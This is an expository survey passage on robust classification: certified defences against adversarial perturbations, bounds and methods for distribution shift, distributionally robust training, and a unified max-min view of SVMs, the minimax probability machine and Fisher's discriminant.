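Yang and colleagues reply to a similar example that Gaussian classes overlap, whereas real image classes appear to be separated. But a sample from these two Gaussian classes would also appear separated. Fewer than one in 10⁶⁰ pairs of inputs from different classes are within 0.4 of each other on all 101 measurements, so any realistic sample would pass the separation test. The matching bound would then be zero, although no classifier can have an error rate below 21.2% under attack. The measured distances rule out the simplest explanation for poor robustness, that the images in these data sets are too close together, but they don't show whether accuracy and robustness conflict on new images.

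### Certificates from a convex outer set

A failed attack does not prove that a network is robust. Brau and colleagues note that deciding exactly whether any attack of a given size can change a label is NP-complete for the common ReLU networks, so no known algorithm is efficient in every case. (A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.) Wong and Kolter used a faster method that is not exact.

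As an attacker moves an image around its box, the network's outputs trace out a set that is generally not convex. Wong and Kolter enclose it in a convex one. Suppose that the input v of a ReLU can range from l < 0 to u > 0. Its output z is exactly max(0, v), but they allow every z with

z ≥ 0, z ≥ v and z ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

These three inequalities describe a triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU. Finding the smallest lead of the correct class over another class is now a linear program. If that lead is positive for every other class, no output in the outer set has the wrong label, so no attack in the box can succeed.

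Solving the linear program for every image is too slow, but any feasible solution of its dual gives a valid lower bound on the lead. Wong and Kolter compute one with a single backward pass through a slightly modified network, plus further passes to find the ranges l and u. This is fast enough to use the bound as the training objective.

The bound is loose because the outer set contains outputs that no input produces. Suppose a network applies two ReLUs to the same number v, which lies between −1 and 1, subtracts the second result from the first and adds 0.4. The true lead is always 0.4. But at v = 0, the triangles allow the first ReLU to output 0 and the second to output 0.5, so the lead can be −0.1 and the bound gives no certificate. Such errors accumulate in a deep network because each layer's ranges are computed from the outer sets of the layers before it.

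On MNIST, with an attack size of 0.1, the network trained on the bound misclassified 1.8% of the unaltered test images and 4.1% under PGD. The certificate guaranteed at most 5.8% errors under any attack in the box, so the true worst-case error was between 4.1% and 5.8%. An ordinary network misclassified 82% under PGD, and its bound was an uninformative 100%. On house numbers, even with an attack size of 0.01, the robustly trained network's worst-case error could only be placed between 34% and 41%. Training on MNIST took five hours, 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation, and the method could not handle images as large as those in ImageNet.

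### Robust accuracy in 2026

The best networks are now much more robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles results from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks. RobustBench tests them with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The robust accuracies below are the highest in the *VanillaBench* comparison.

| Data set | Attack size | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without attack | Best ordinary network, without attack |
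|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The CIFAR-10 figure compares with the 43.5% that Yang and colleagues measured for adversarial training at the same attack size. Robustness still reduces accuracy on unaltered images. The last column overstates this loss, because the best ordinary networks also have better architectures. When Bunzel compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture, the average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

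These accuracies are upper limits on worst-case accuracy, since a stronger attack could lower them. Certified accuracy is a lower limit. It is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which there is a proof that no attack of the stated size can change the label.

Large networks can be certified by limiting how far each layer can stretch distances. If no layer can increase the Euclidean distance between two inputs, the lead of the top class over the runner-up shrinks by at most √2 times the distance the image moves. With a lead of 1.4, the label therefore cannot change until the image has moved about 0.99. This resembles the linear case, where dividing the score by the length of w gives the distance to the boundary, but here the result is only a lower bound on that distance.

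In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks of this kind with one to two billion parameters. They report the highest certified accuracies for such networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with a gain of up to 8 points on ImageNet at a Euclidean attack size of 1. Earlier designs had gained little from more parameters.

Their certificates do not cover the attacks in the table. Changing all 150,528 colour values of a standard 224 × 224 ImageNet input by 4/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 6.1, far beyond a certified distance of 1. Changing every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a distance of 1.7.

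Attackers also don't have to stay inside any of these sets. Wong and Kolter mention specially made glasses that fooled face recognition software and simple rotations that fooled image classifiers. Both can change many colour values by far more than 8/255.

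## When the distribution changes after training

An attacker picks the most harmful change to an input, but data often changes without an attacker. When a hospital replaces its scanner, a flu season begins, or doctors revise the definition of a disease, new cases no longer follow the distribution that produced the training data. This is called a distribution shift.

### Inputs, class proportions and labels

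The joint distribution of an input x and its label y factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y).

Under covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes, while the probability p(y | x) that a given input has a given label stays the same. Under label shift, the class proportions p(y) change, while the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x | y), stays the same. Under concept shift, p(y | x) itself changes, so the correct label for a given input may change.

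Methods that build one set per class depend on p(x | y). Label shift does not change this distribution, but covariate shift usually does. Suppose half of a clinic's patients are young, and a disease affects 10% of young patients and 40% of old ones. Then 60% of the healthy patients are young. If the share of young patients falls to 20%, only 27% of the healthy patients are young, even though the risk at each age has not changed. A region that contained 95% of the healthy class may now contain much less of it.

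### Coverage after a shift

Let p be the distribution of one class before the shift and q its distribution afterwards, and suppose that a region misses 5% of the class under p. The total variation distance between p and q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Falling outside the region is an event, so

share missed after the shift ≤ 5% + total variation distance.

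A second bound uses the density ratio q(x)/p(x). If this ratio is at most R everywhere, no event can become more than R times as likely, so the region's miss rate is at most R × 5%. For R = 4, the bound is 20%. Neither bound can be improved in general, because the shift may move probability onto exactly the cases the region misses.

Neither proof uses the shape of the region, so the bounds also apply to the event that a classifier makes an error, whether or not it was trained robustly.

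Small movements do less harm if a margin δ separates two regions with 95% coverage. If at most a fraction ρ of a class moves by δ/2 or more, the error rate is at most 5% + ρ. If we know only the average movement ε, at most a fraction 2ε/δ can move that far, so the error rate is at most 5% + 2ε/δ. For the Gaussian classes with means 4 apart, the half-spaces that contain 95% of each class leave a margin of 0.71. With an average movement of 0.02, the error rate is therefore at most 10.6%.

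Training data alone cannot determine the total variation distance or the largest density ratio, because the data contain no information about q. Ten thousand scans from an old machine don't show whether a new machine produces the same images or completely different ones. Even a sample from q does not determine either quantity. Two samples from the same continuous distribution almost never share a point, so the total variation distance between the samples is 1 although the distributions are identical. The density ratio can also be very large where neither sample has any points.

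Checking a single region is much easier. If 59 new inputs of a class all fall inside it, its coverage after the shift is at least 95% with 95% confidence. The calculation is the same as for calibration without a shift.

### A moved mean

In the example for the minimax probability machine, each class mean is κ = 2 standard deviations from the boundary, which gives a Chebyshev bound of 20%. If one class mean moves one standard deviation towards the boundary, the bound rises to 50%.

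| Movement towards the boundary | Chebyshev bound | Error rate if the class is Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 50% | 15.9% |
| 1.5 | 80% | 30.9% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% |

Doubling the standard deviation without moving the mean has the same effect as moving the mean 1 unit toward the boundary, because either change leaves the mean one standard deviation from the boundary.

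The direction of the shift matters as much as its size. A shift parallel to the boundary does not change the error rate. With 100 measurements, a shift of length 1 in a random direction typically has a component of only about 0.1 towards or away from the boundary. A shift of 0.1 towards the boundary raises the Gaussian error rate from 2.3% to 2.9%, but a guarantee against every shift of length 1 must allow for an error rate of 15.9%.

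### Changes in class proportions

Bounds that hold for each class separately still hold under label shift. If a classifier misclassifies at most 5% of positive inputs and 20% of negative ones, its overall error rate is at most 20% whatever the new class proportions. The minimax probability machine, class-specific confidence regions and Neyman–Pearson thresholds all give bounds of this kind.

A bound on the overall error rate can fail badly when the class proportions change after training. Suppose that 95% of the training cases are negative, and that a classifier errs on 1% of them and on 21% of the positive cases. Its overall error rate is 2%. If the classes become equally common, the overall error rate rises to 11%, even though the error rate on each class is unchanged. The minimax risk has the same weakness because it also bounds only the overall error rate.

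Even if error rates stay the same, the share of positive predictions that are correct can change when the proportion of positive cases changes. If the classes are equally common and 5% of each is misclassified, 95% of positive predictions are correct. If only 1% of cases are positive, that share drops to 16%.

Label shift is also unusually easy to detect. If a classifier labels a share t of positive inputs and a share f of negative inputs as positive, label shift changes neither t nor f. If the new proportion of positives is π, the overall share of positive predictions is πt + (1 − π)f, which we can solve for π. With t = 95% and f = 5%, a drop in positive predictions from 50% to 14% means that π has fallen from 50% to 10%. This calculation requires no new labels, but it is wrong if the distribution of inputs within a class has also changed.

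### When an input deserves a different label

Suppose a clinic lowers its blood pressure threshold for diagnosing hypertension from 140 to 130. Its patients are the same, but a classifier with its boundary at 140 now mislabels everyone between 130 and 140.

Larger sets do not help, because a reading of 135 is negative (healthy) under the old definition and positive under the new one. To cover both definitions, both sets must contain that reading, so no boundary can separate them. The same happens with any input whose label might change, whatever the shape of the sets.

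If the correct label changes for a fraction c of inputs, the error rate rises by at most c. Wasserstein sets that penalize label changes rather than forbid them also guard against some average amount of relabelling. But neither the bound nor these sets can identify the affected inputs, because that requires labels from after the change.

### When robust training selects the ordinary classifier

One way to prepare for a shift is to choose the classifier with the lowest worst-case error over all distributions that satisfy the density-ratio bound. If the bound is 4 and the ordinary error rate is e, the worst-case distribution gives the misclassified inputs four times their usual probability, so the worst-case error is 4e, capped at 100%. The classifier with the lowest e therefore also has the lowest worst-case error, so this method leads to the same choice as ordinary training.

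Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that the same thing happens for a large family of ambiguity sets. An f-divergence is the average, under p, of f(q(x, y)/p(x, y)) for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. When f(r) = r ln r, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each ambiguity set contains every distribution q whose divergence from p is at most δ and that gives no probability to cases impossible under p.

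To see why the result holds, consider how q can reweight the misclassified inputs. If their weights differ, replacing each with the average weight leaves the error rate under q the same and, because f is convex, doesn't increase the divergence. The same is true of the correctly classified inputs. The worst case therefore needs only one weight for all errors and one for everything else, and the worst-case error E depends on the classifier only through e. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, E is the largest number that satisfies

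E ln(E/e) + (1 − E) ln((1 − E)/(1 − e)) ≤ δ.

With δ = 0.5, an ordinary error rate of 5% gives a worst case of 38%, and 10% gives about 50%. E rises with e until it reaches 100% at e = 61%, and all classifiers with higher ordinary error rates have the same worst case.

The theorem requires the 0-1 loss, which counts errors, and a worst-case error below 100%. It holds for any collection of classifiers and for error rates on a finite sample. Tuning a classifier by its worst-case error on validation data therefore leads to the same settings as tuning it by its ordinary error.

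In practice, training uses a smoother loss such as the hinge or logistic loss. Hu and colleagues show that if the true distribution is known and every possible classifier is available, robust training again has a solution that makes the best predictions for the training distribution, provided that f is differentiable and the loss is a standard one. They also show that with finite data and a restricted class, such as linear classifiers, a solution of the robust problem also solves an ordinary training problem with a steeper loss. The robust classifier can differ from the ordinary one, but the steeper loss mainly makes it more sensitive to outliers.

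These results do not extend to Wasserstein sets. In the six-point example, the boundaries x₁ = 0.5 and x₁ = 1.9 both classify every training point correctly, so they have zero error under every reweighting. A Wasserstein set allows points to move, and moving (2, 0) by 0.1 is enough to push it over the second boundary.

### Reweighting whole groups

Hu and colleagues' remedy is to restrict the ambiguity set. The user divides the training data into groups, for example by class, subcategory, hospital or year. The proportions of the groups can change, but the distribution of cases within each group stays fixed. When the groups are the classes, this kind of change is called label shift.

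If f(r) = (r − 1)² and δ is not too large, the worst-case error is

average error + √δ × standard deviation of the groups' error rates.

Suppose one group contains 90% of cases and another contains 10%. Classifier A errs on 10% of both. Classifier B errs on 2% of the large group and 82% of the small one, which is also 10% on average. The standard deviation across groups is zero for A and 24 points for B. With δ = 0.25, the worst-case error is 10% for A and 22% for B. B reaches its worst case when the small group grows to 25% of cases. Reweighting individual cases instead of groups would give both classifiers the same worst case.

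Hu and colleagues compared linear classifiers on eight data sets with the classes as groups, and on four with subcategories as groups. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence with δ = 0.5 and 50 random splits. The table shows unweighted averages over the data sets, and "worst case" means the worst change in group proportions.

| Training method | Classes: no shift | Classes: worst case | Subcategories: no shift | Subcategories: worst case |
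|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.3% | 34.0% | 21.6% | 43.1% |
| Robust, individual cases reweighted | 20.3% | 34.2% | 26.6% | 46.8% |
| Robust, groups reweighted | 23.0% | 26.0% | 28.9% | 36.1% |

Reweighting individual cases raised the ordinary error without improving the worst case on average. Reweighting groups improved the worst case on 11 of the 12 tasks, but raised the ordinary error considerably. With classes as groups, it raises the error by 4.7 points if the distribution stays the same and lowers it by 8 points in the worst case. If these were the only two possibilities, it would reduce the expected error only when the worst case had a probability above about 37%.

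The tests also used the same groups and δ as the training. They show that the method works against the shift it was designed for, but a real shift may be different.

### Bounds for one particular shift

Worst-case analysis does not reveal how well a classifier will do after the shift that actually occurs. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, therefore bound the loss under a single target distribution T, after training on data from a source distribution S. Let W be the Wasserstein distance between S and T, and let L be the most that the loss of any allowed decision can change per unit of input movement. With high probability, the loss of ordinary training under T exceeds the best possible loss there by at most

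L × W + (best loss under S − best loss under T) + sampling error.

For Wasserstein-robust training with radius r, the first term changes to

L × (distance from T to the nearest distribution within r of S) + penalty.

The penalty is how much worse the best decision for S can get within the radius. A larger r brings the ambiguity set closer to T but raises the penalty. Once r reaches W, that distance is zero and only the penalty keeps growing. The theorem assumes bounded inputs and losses. For many standard problems, the sampling error shrinks like 1/√n.

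This trade-off does not show that robust training does better. L has to cover the most sensitive decision allowed, while the penalty depends only on the best decision for S. For a linear classifier with the hinge loss, sensitivity is the length of w. If w may have length up to 10 and the best w for S has length 2, a shift of 0.5 adds 5 to the first bound and only 1 to the second with r = 0.5. But with enough data, ordinary training also finds a w of length about 2, so the same shift cannot raise its loss by much more than 1.

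An example from the paper illustrates the same point. The loss is |1 − xz| for a decision x between 0 and 1, and z is always 1 during training. Ordinary training and Wasserstein training with any radius below 1 both choose x = 1, and the Wasserstein bound is never lower than the ordinary one.

The paper also examines robust satisficing, in which the user chooses an acceptable training loss τ instead of a radius. The method then minimises the rate k at which the loss can rise above τ as the distribution moves away from the training data. In the example, setting τ = 0.6 gives x = 0.4. If z then changes to 3, the loss is 0.2, compared with 2 for the other two methods. If z stays at 1, the loss is 0.6 instead of zero.

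For an SVM with fixed labels and unbounded inputs, robust satisficing and Wasserstein training produce the same family of regularised classifiers. The worst-case hinge loss rises by ‖w‖* per unit of distance, so robust satisficing minimises ‖w‖* subject to an average hinge loss of at most τ, while Wasserstein training minimises the average hinge loss plus a multiple of ‖w‖*. These problems have the same family of solutions because both are convex. In practice, the choice depends on whether the user finds it easier to specify a tolerable loss for robust satisficing or a distance for Wasserstein training.

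Li and colleagues find that the choice between Wasserstein training and robust satisficing should depend on what the user knows about the shift. If its size is known but its direction is not, their bounds favour Wasserstein training with r equal to that size. If the direction is known and the user greatly underestimates the size, the bounds can favour robust satisficing.

In the simulations, a shop orders two products before it knows the demand. Across 500 shifts of known size in random directions, Wasserstein training generally had lower losses than robust satisficing, which did worse overall than ordinary training. Wasserstein training's gain over ordinary training was uneven. Robust orders favoured the product with the higher shortage cost, which helped when demand for that product rose but could hurt when demand for the other rose.

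These simulations allowed only Gaussian distributions with a shifted mean. With an unrestricted Wasserstein set, the penalty for this loss is the same for every order, so robust training would again have reduced to ordinary training.

### Corrupted photographs and turning cars

Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, tested what happens when a shift is larger than the method allows for. For each image, they used a neural network to assign a probability to each of 1,000 ImageNet labels, then listed every label whose probability was above a cut-off. The list was meant to contain the true label for 90% of images. They scored each image as one minus the probability of its true label and used 1,000 clean images to set the score threshold.

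The test images were the other 49,000, corrupted with Gaussian noise, motion blur or fog at five levels of severity. Without an adjustment for the shift, coverage under Gaussian noise fell from 87% at the lowest severity to 50% at the highest.

The allowances follow the earlier bounds. If no score rises by more than η, adding η to the threshold preserves the coverage. If another fraction ρ of the scores can change arbitrarily, the threshold must first cover 90% + ρ of the clean scores. The table shows the results for motion blur at the lowest severity, over 200 random choices of the calibration images. To allow for sampling error, the methods labelled "Wasserstein" add a further 0.02 to the threshold, and the conformal methods use a higher quantile.

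| Method | Average coverage | Trials with at least 90% coverage | Median list length | Trials that listed all 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance | 87.4% | 1.5% | 1.8 | 0% |
| Conformal, η = 0.008 | 94.8% | 100% | 4.4 | 3% |
| Wasserstein, η = 0.008 | 91.8% | 73% | 2.7 | 3.5% |
| Conformal (average guarantee), η = 0.002, ρ = 0.02 | 90.7% | 74.5% | 2.5 | 0% |
| Conformal (high confidence), η = 0.002, ρ = 0.02 | 96.0% | 100% | 6.8 | 0% |
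| Wasserstein, η = 0.002, ρ = 0.02 | 96.7% | 98% | 10.7 | 34% |

The last method often gave a useless list because scores cannot exceed 1, so adding a constant to a threshold already near 1 can admit every label.

Long and colleagues chose η = 0.002 and ρ = 0.02 so that the method with the average guarantee reached 90% at the lowest severity. A user would not normally know enough about the shifted data to choose values this way. With the same values, the high-confidence conformal method met its target at the two lowest severities for all three corruptions, then failed more often as severity increased. The Wasserstein method still met its target in roughly 40% of trials at the highest severity, but it did so by listing all the labels.

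A second experiment used natural shifts in recorded traffic. A simple model predicted a vehicle's position six seconds ahead by assuming constant speed and direction, and the method drew a circle around the prediction, meant to contain the true position 90% of the time. The radius needed for 90% coverage was almost the same in Boston and Singapore, at 23.9 metres in one city and 23.7 in the other, but it rose from 20.2 metres for vehicles driving straight to 29.7 for vehicles making a turn. A circle calibrated on straight driving contained only 66.9% of the turning vehicles.

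An allowance of 8 metres restored the coverage to 92%, with a radius of about 31 metres. But that choice would be obvious only to someone who already knew how much turning adds to the error. The comparison of cities also shows that intuition can mislead, since many people would have expected a change of country to matter more than turning.

### Robust and ordinary training on shifted data

These experiments adjust a threshold after training. Evidence that robust training itself helps is more mixed. Giovannelli, Tan and Vicente (2026), in *Stochastic set-valued optimization and its application to robust learning*, train each model on both the average of the largest losses and the average of the smallest. The first is the conditional value-at-risk that the nu-SVM also controls. They report better robustness and less variable results under distribution shift than with ordinary training, with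 competitive accuracy.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) helps show where such gains come from, although its models predict numbers instead of classes. On a perturbed test set, as the probability of a shift increased from 0 to 0.25, the squared-error loss rose from 1.10 to 1.56 with ordinary training and from 0.98 to 1.38 with Wasserstein training. The robust method was better throughout, but both losses increased by about 40%. It was also about 10% better on the standard test set, which had no shift. Most of its advantage therefore looks like the usual benefit of regularisation rather than special protection against shifts.

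Natural shifts between places can be smaller than the differences within each place. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) includes results for XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, on data from Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. Its average accuracy was 79.1% within a state and 78.2% when applied to another state. For the subpopulation with the lowest accuracy, the figures were 66.1% and 64.3%. Moving to another state lowered average accuracy by about one point, while the lowest subpopulation accuracy was already 13 points below the average within a state. This supports using structured sets, provided that someone knows which groups to protect.

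An earlier large comparison, *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), included several robust methods and concluded that improving accuracy on unshifted data is likely to improve it after a shift. It also identified label shift as a promising target. For decision problems with tight constraints, *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization* (2026) finds that ordinary training tends to cope well with moderate shifts. One likely reason is that the constraints leave a robust method few other decisions to choose from.

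### Choosing a radius

In much of the theory of Wasserstein sets, the recommended radius shrinks as the number of training examples n grows, often in proportion to 1/√n. This radius covers the difference between a sample and the distribution it came from, so with 10,000 examples it might be 0.01, no matter how much the data from a new hospital differ from the training data. A radius for distribution shift must not shrink with n, and it has to be set using information from outside the training sample.

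Sometimes we know how large a shift to allow for from the physics of the measurement, as with a scale of known accuracy. Otherwise, we can estimate it from past shifts. Suppose a classifier has already moved to m new hospitals, and each time we recorded how far the 95% quantile of each class's scores moved towards the boundary. If the next move is exchangeable with these, the probability that its shift exceeds the largest past shift is at most 1/(m + 1) for each class. This bound is 5% with nineteen past moves, but about 17% with five.

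Tuning the radius on validation data from the old distribution selects the radius that works best without a shift, so it does not solve the problem. Long and colleagues also point out that a set whose radius is chosen by trial is no longer guaranteed to contain the true distribution. For sets based on groups, Hu and colleagues suggest using cross-validation to estimate both the average error and the variation between groups, then raising δ until the user is satisfied with the balance. This shows the trade-off, but the user still has to judge how likely the shift is.

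A radius that is too large can be worse than a radius of zero. For example, a Wasserstein-robust SVM might be trained on two equally common classes whose means are a distance D apart. Each point's hinge loss is at least one minus its label (±1) times its score, so the average hinge loss is at least 1 − ‖w‖D/2. Adding the penalty ε‖w‖, where ε is the radius, gives an objective of at least 1 + (ε − D/2)‖w‖. If ε is D/2 or more, no classifier can achieve a lower objective than w = 0, which ignores the input. For classes with means 4 apart, this happens at a radius of 2, even if the distribution doesn't actually shift.

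The damage can start well before that point. Li and colleagues simulated ten stores that had to order stock in advance, knowing that demand would rise but not by how much. When early orders were cheap compared with emergency orders, Wasserstein training with too large a radius filled the stores so quickly that emergency costs fell almost to zero. Increasing the radius further added little except unsold stock, and the total cost rose well above that of ordinary training, which had made no allowance for the increase in demand.

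## What the different sets have in common

Most of the classifiers in the earlier sections solve the same max-min problem and differ only in their uncertainty sets. Takeda and colleagues showed this for the hard-margin SVM, the nu-SVM, the minimax probability machine (MPM) and Fisher's discriminant analysis. Their unified model also covers overlapping sets, which the proof in the first section does not cover.

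### One problem, several classifiers

The problem depends on the two sets only through D, the set of all differences x₊ − x₋. The margin in direction w is the smallest value of w·d over all d in D. Convex hulls of the training inputs give the hard-margin SVM, and reduced hulls give the direction w of the nu-SVM, which sets b separately. With one ellipsoid of size κ per class, the margin is

w·(μ₊ − μ₋) − κ(σ₊ + σ₋),

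and the MPM is the case in which the ellipsoids just touch.

Fisher's method has no separate set for each class. Its D is a single ellipsoid around μ₊ − μ₋ with the covariance matrix Σ₊ + Σ₋. At size ζ, the margin is

w·(μ₊ − μ₋) − ζ√(σ₊² + σ₋²).

When the growing ellipsoid reaches the origin, the best margin is zero. The direction that attains it maximises w·(μ₊ − μ₋)/√(σ₊² + σ₋²), which is Fisher's criterion.

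The two formulas can lead to different classifiers. Suppose the class means differ by the same amount on two measurements. Positive inputs vary only on the first, with a standard deviation of 2, and negative inputs only on the second, with a standard deviation of 1. For weights that add up to one, the MPM minimises 2|w₁| + |w₂|, which gives the measurements weights of 0 and 1. Fisher's method minimises 4w₁² + w₂², which gives weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

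The single ellipsoid also has a probabilistic interpretation, which El Ghaoui found missing in Fisher's method. Σ₊ + Σ₋ is the covariance matrix of the difference between a positive and a negative input drawn independently. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, the probability that the positive input scores no higher than the negative one is at most 1/(1 + ζ²). For the classes with means 4 apart and variance 1, ζ² is 8 and the bound is 11%. The bound limits ranking errors and does not involve b, so it does not help place the boundary.

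### Disjoint, touching and overlapping sets

The best margin is positive if the sets are disjoint, zero if they only touch, and negative if they overlap enough that the origin is inside D. A margin of −δ in direction w means that the sets must move apart by δ along w before a boundary perpendicular to w can separate them. As two disjoint sets grow, the best margin goes from positive to zero to negative.

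| Sets | Disjoint | Touching | Overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hulls | Hard-margin SVM | No named method | Extended nu-SVM with a cap of 1 |
| Reduced hulls | nu-SVM | Finds the lower limit of ν | Extended nu-SVM |
| One ellipsoid per class | Maximum-margin version of the MPM | MPM | New in 2012 |
| One ellipsoid for the difference | Maximum-margin version of Fisher's method | Fisher's method | New in 2012 |

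The two entries marked as new show a practical use of the unified model. Takeda and colleagues knew of no classifier for overlapping ellipsoids and obtained one by treating ellipsoids the way the extended nu-SVM treats reduced hulls.

The condition ‖w‖ = 1 makes the problem much harder when the sets overlap. The vectors of length one form a sphere, which is not convex, since the midpoint of two of them is shorter than one. If the sets are disjoint, we can instead allow every w of length at most one. These vectors form a convex set, and the solution still has length one because lengthening w increases a positive margin. If the sets overlap, every margin is negative, so shortening w improves it and the optimum is the useless solution w = 0. To exclude it, we have to require a length of at least one, and the region outside a ball is not convex.

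When the origin is inside D, the task is to find the point on the boundary of D nearest to the origin. There may be several such points, as well as local minima that are farther away.

For example, let the negative set be the square with corners (0, 0) and (4, 4), and the positive set the square with corners (3, 2) and (7, 6). Moving the positive square 1 unit to the right separates them, and so does moving it 2 units up. The horizontal direction has a margin of −1 and the vertical one a margin of −2. Turning slightly away from either direction lowers the margin, so an algorithm that starts near the vertical direction may settle there.

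A weaker guarantee still holds when the sets overlap. If the boundary is at x₁ = 3.5, halfway between the two edges, no point of either square is more than half a unit on the wrong side. In general, the limit is δ/2 for an overlap of width δ.

### The extended nu-SVM

When the reduced hulls overlap, the ordinary nu-SVM returns w = 0. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2003, which replaces the term ½‖w‖² with a fixed length:

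minimise −νρ + (1/m)Σξᵢ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ, ξᵢ ≥ 0 and ‖w‖ = 1.

In the extended nu-SVM, the required score ρ may be negative. For any fixed w, the remaining problem is a linear program, and Barbero and colleagues show that its dual computes the margin between the two reduced hulls in direction w. The extended nu-SVM therefore maximises the average signed distance of the νm worst training points, as the nu-SVM does, but it also works when the largest achievable average is negative. If the reduced hulls are disjoint, the two methods give the same result.

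The overlapping six-point example has positive points at (2, 0), (2, 2) and (−1.5, 1) and negative points at (−1, 1), (−2, 0) and (−2, 2). The ordinary nu-SVM needs ν above 3/8. At ν = 1/3 the cap is 1, so the sets are the full convex hulls, and the stray positive point (−1.5, 1) lies inside the negative triangle. Turning the horizontal direction by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71), improves the margin from −0.5 to −0.35, because the stray point is closer to the triangle's sloping sides than to its tip at (−1, 1). By symmetry, the direction (0.71, −0.71) is equally good, so the best classifier is not unique.

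The offset is not unique either. For the first of these directions, every line x₁ + x₂ = t with t between −0.25 and 1 gives the two worst points the same average. The halfway rule gives t = −0.25, which misclassifies three of the six points, while any t above zero in this range misclassifies only the stray one. Takeda and colleagues mention a better way to choose b, which is to fit a statistical model to the training scores once w is known.

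According to Takeda and colleagues, Pérez-Cruz and his co-authors found that the extended version often predicted better than the ordinary nu-SVM. The larger range of ν gives a user more classifiers to choose from, but it makes the problem harder to solve.

### Searching when the sets overlap

Takeda and colleagues generalise a search method for the extended nu-SVM to any pair of convex sets. Let g(w) be the margin in direction w, without the condition on length. The search starts from a unit vector w and repeats two steps.

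1. Replace the sphere with the plane that touches it at w, which contains all v with w·v = 1. Find the v on this plane with the largest g(v). This is a convex problem.
2. Divide v by its length to get the new w. Stop when v hardly differs from the old w.

No round can make the margin worse. The old w lies on the plane, so g(v) is at least g(w). Every other point on the plane has length greater than one, so dividing v by its length moves a negative margin closer to zero.

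In the six-point example, suppose the search starts from the direction (0.8, 0.6), which has a margin of −0.4. The best point on the plane is (0.714, 0.714), which rescales to the optimal direction in one round. A search that starts from (1, 0) can fail because all points (1, t) with t between −1 and 1 have the same margin of −0.5. If the solver returns (1, 0) itself, the search stops at once, although turning in either direction would improve the margin.

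Takeda and colleagues prove that the search ends after a finite number of rounds for any positive tolerance. They also prove that the result is a local optimum if every curvature of g is below g(w), which is negative. As stated, this condition can never hold, because g is linear along w and so has zero curvature in that direction. The proof works if one checks only the directions perpendicular to w. Smooth sets such as ellipsoids can then meet the condition, but hulls cannot, because their margin is piecewise linear. The search that starts at (1, 0) shows what may happen with hulls.

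Barbero and colleagues developed RapMinos, a faster local method for reduced hulls that also handles other ways of measuring the length of w. Takeda and Sugiyama's 2008 algorithm searches for the global optimum of the extended nu-SVM.

### From sets of means to expected loss

If the sets contain only possible class means, a wide gap does not ensure few errors, as the first section showed. Takeda and colleagues prove a result that partly bridges this distance. Suppose the distribution of each class belongs to a known convex family, and let U₊ and U₋ contain the means of its members. Let φ(s) be a loss that never rises as the score s in the correct direction grows, and let π₊ and π₋ be the class proportions. Evaluating the loss at the class means gives

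J = π₊φ(w·x₊ + b) + π₋φ(−w·x₋ − b).

For a fixed w, the minimum of J over b depends only on the gap w·(x₊ − x₋) and does not increase as the gap widens. The max-min direction has the widest worst-case gap, so it has the lowest worst-case J, denoted J*.

The quantity of interest is the average loss over individual inputs, not the loss at their mean. If φ is convex, the average is at least as large as the loss at the mean. If the second derivative of φ is also at most K, the average exceeds it by at most K/2 times the variance of the scores. For inputs within a distance r of the origin and w of length one, that variance is at most r². The lowest achievable worst-case expected loss therefore lies between

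J* and J* + Kr²/2.

Takeda and colleagues state the distance condition for the class means, but the proof requires it for the inputs. The means of two classes can stay fixed while the spread of their inputs, and therefore the expected loss, grows without limit.

For the logistic loss ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), K is ¼. With r = 1 the interval is 0.125 wide, narrow enough to be informative, since the loss at a score of zero is 0.69. With r = 10 it is 12.5 wide, too wide to be useful. The hinge loss is excluded because it has a kink. The offset b may be chosen after the worst-case distribution is known, so the result supports the choice of direction but does not settle the offset.

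A follow-up paper, *Using financial risk measures for analyzing generalization performance of machine learning models* (2014), extends the unified model to predicting numbers and detecting outliers. It interprets the model as minimising a worst-case value-at-risk or a conditional value-at-risk, and derives bounds on performance on new data.

### Every loss has its own set

The first section contrasted two ways of training a classifier, minimising an average loss and separating two sets. Kanamori and colleagues show that the first always contains the second. They start from the problem

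minimise −2ρ + (1/m)Σℓ(ρ − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)) subject to ‖w‖ ≤ λ,

where ℓ is convex and never decreases. Its argument is the amount by which a point falls short of the required score ρ.

The derivation follows the one for the nu-SVM, with a price αᵢ ≥ 0 on each point's shortfall ξᵢ. The term −2ρ makes the prices add up to one in each class. Minimising over w subtracts λ‖p − q‖, where p and q are the weighted averages of the positive and negative points. Minimising over ξᵢ leaves −ℓ*(mαᵢ)/m, where

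ℓ*(a) = maximum of az − ℓ(z) over all z

is the convex conjugate of ℓ. The dual problem is therefore to

minimise (1/m)Σℓ*(mαᵢ) + λ‖p − q‖.

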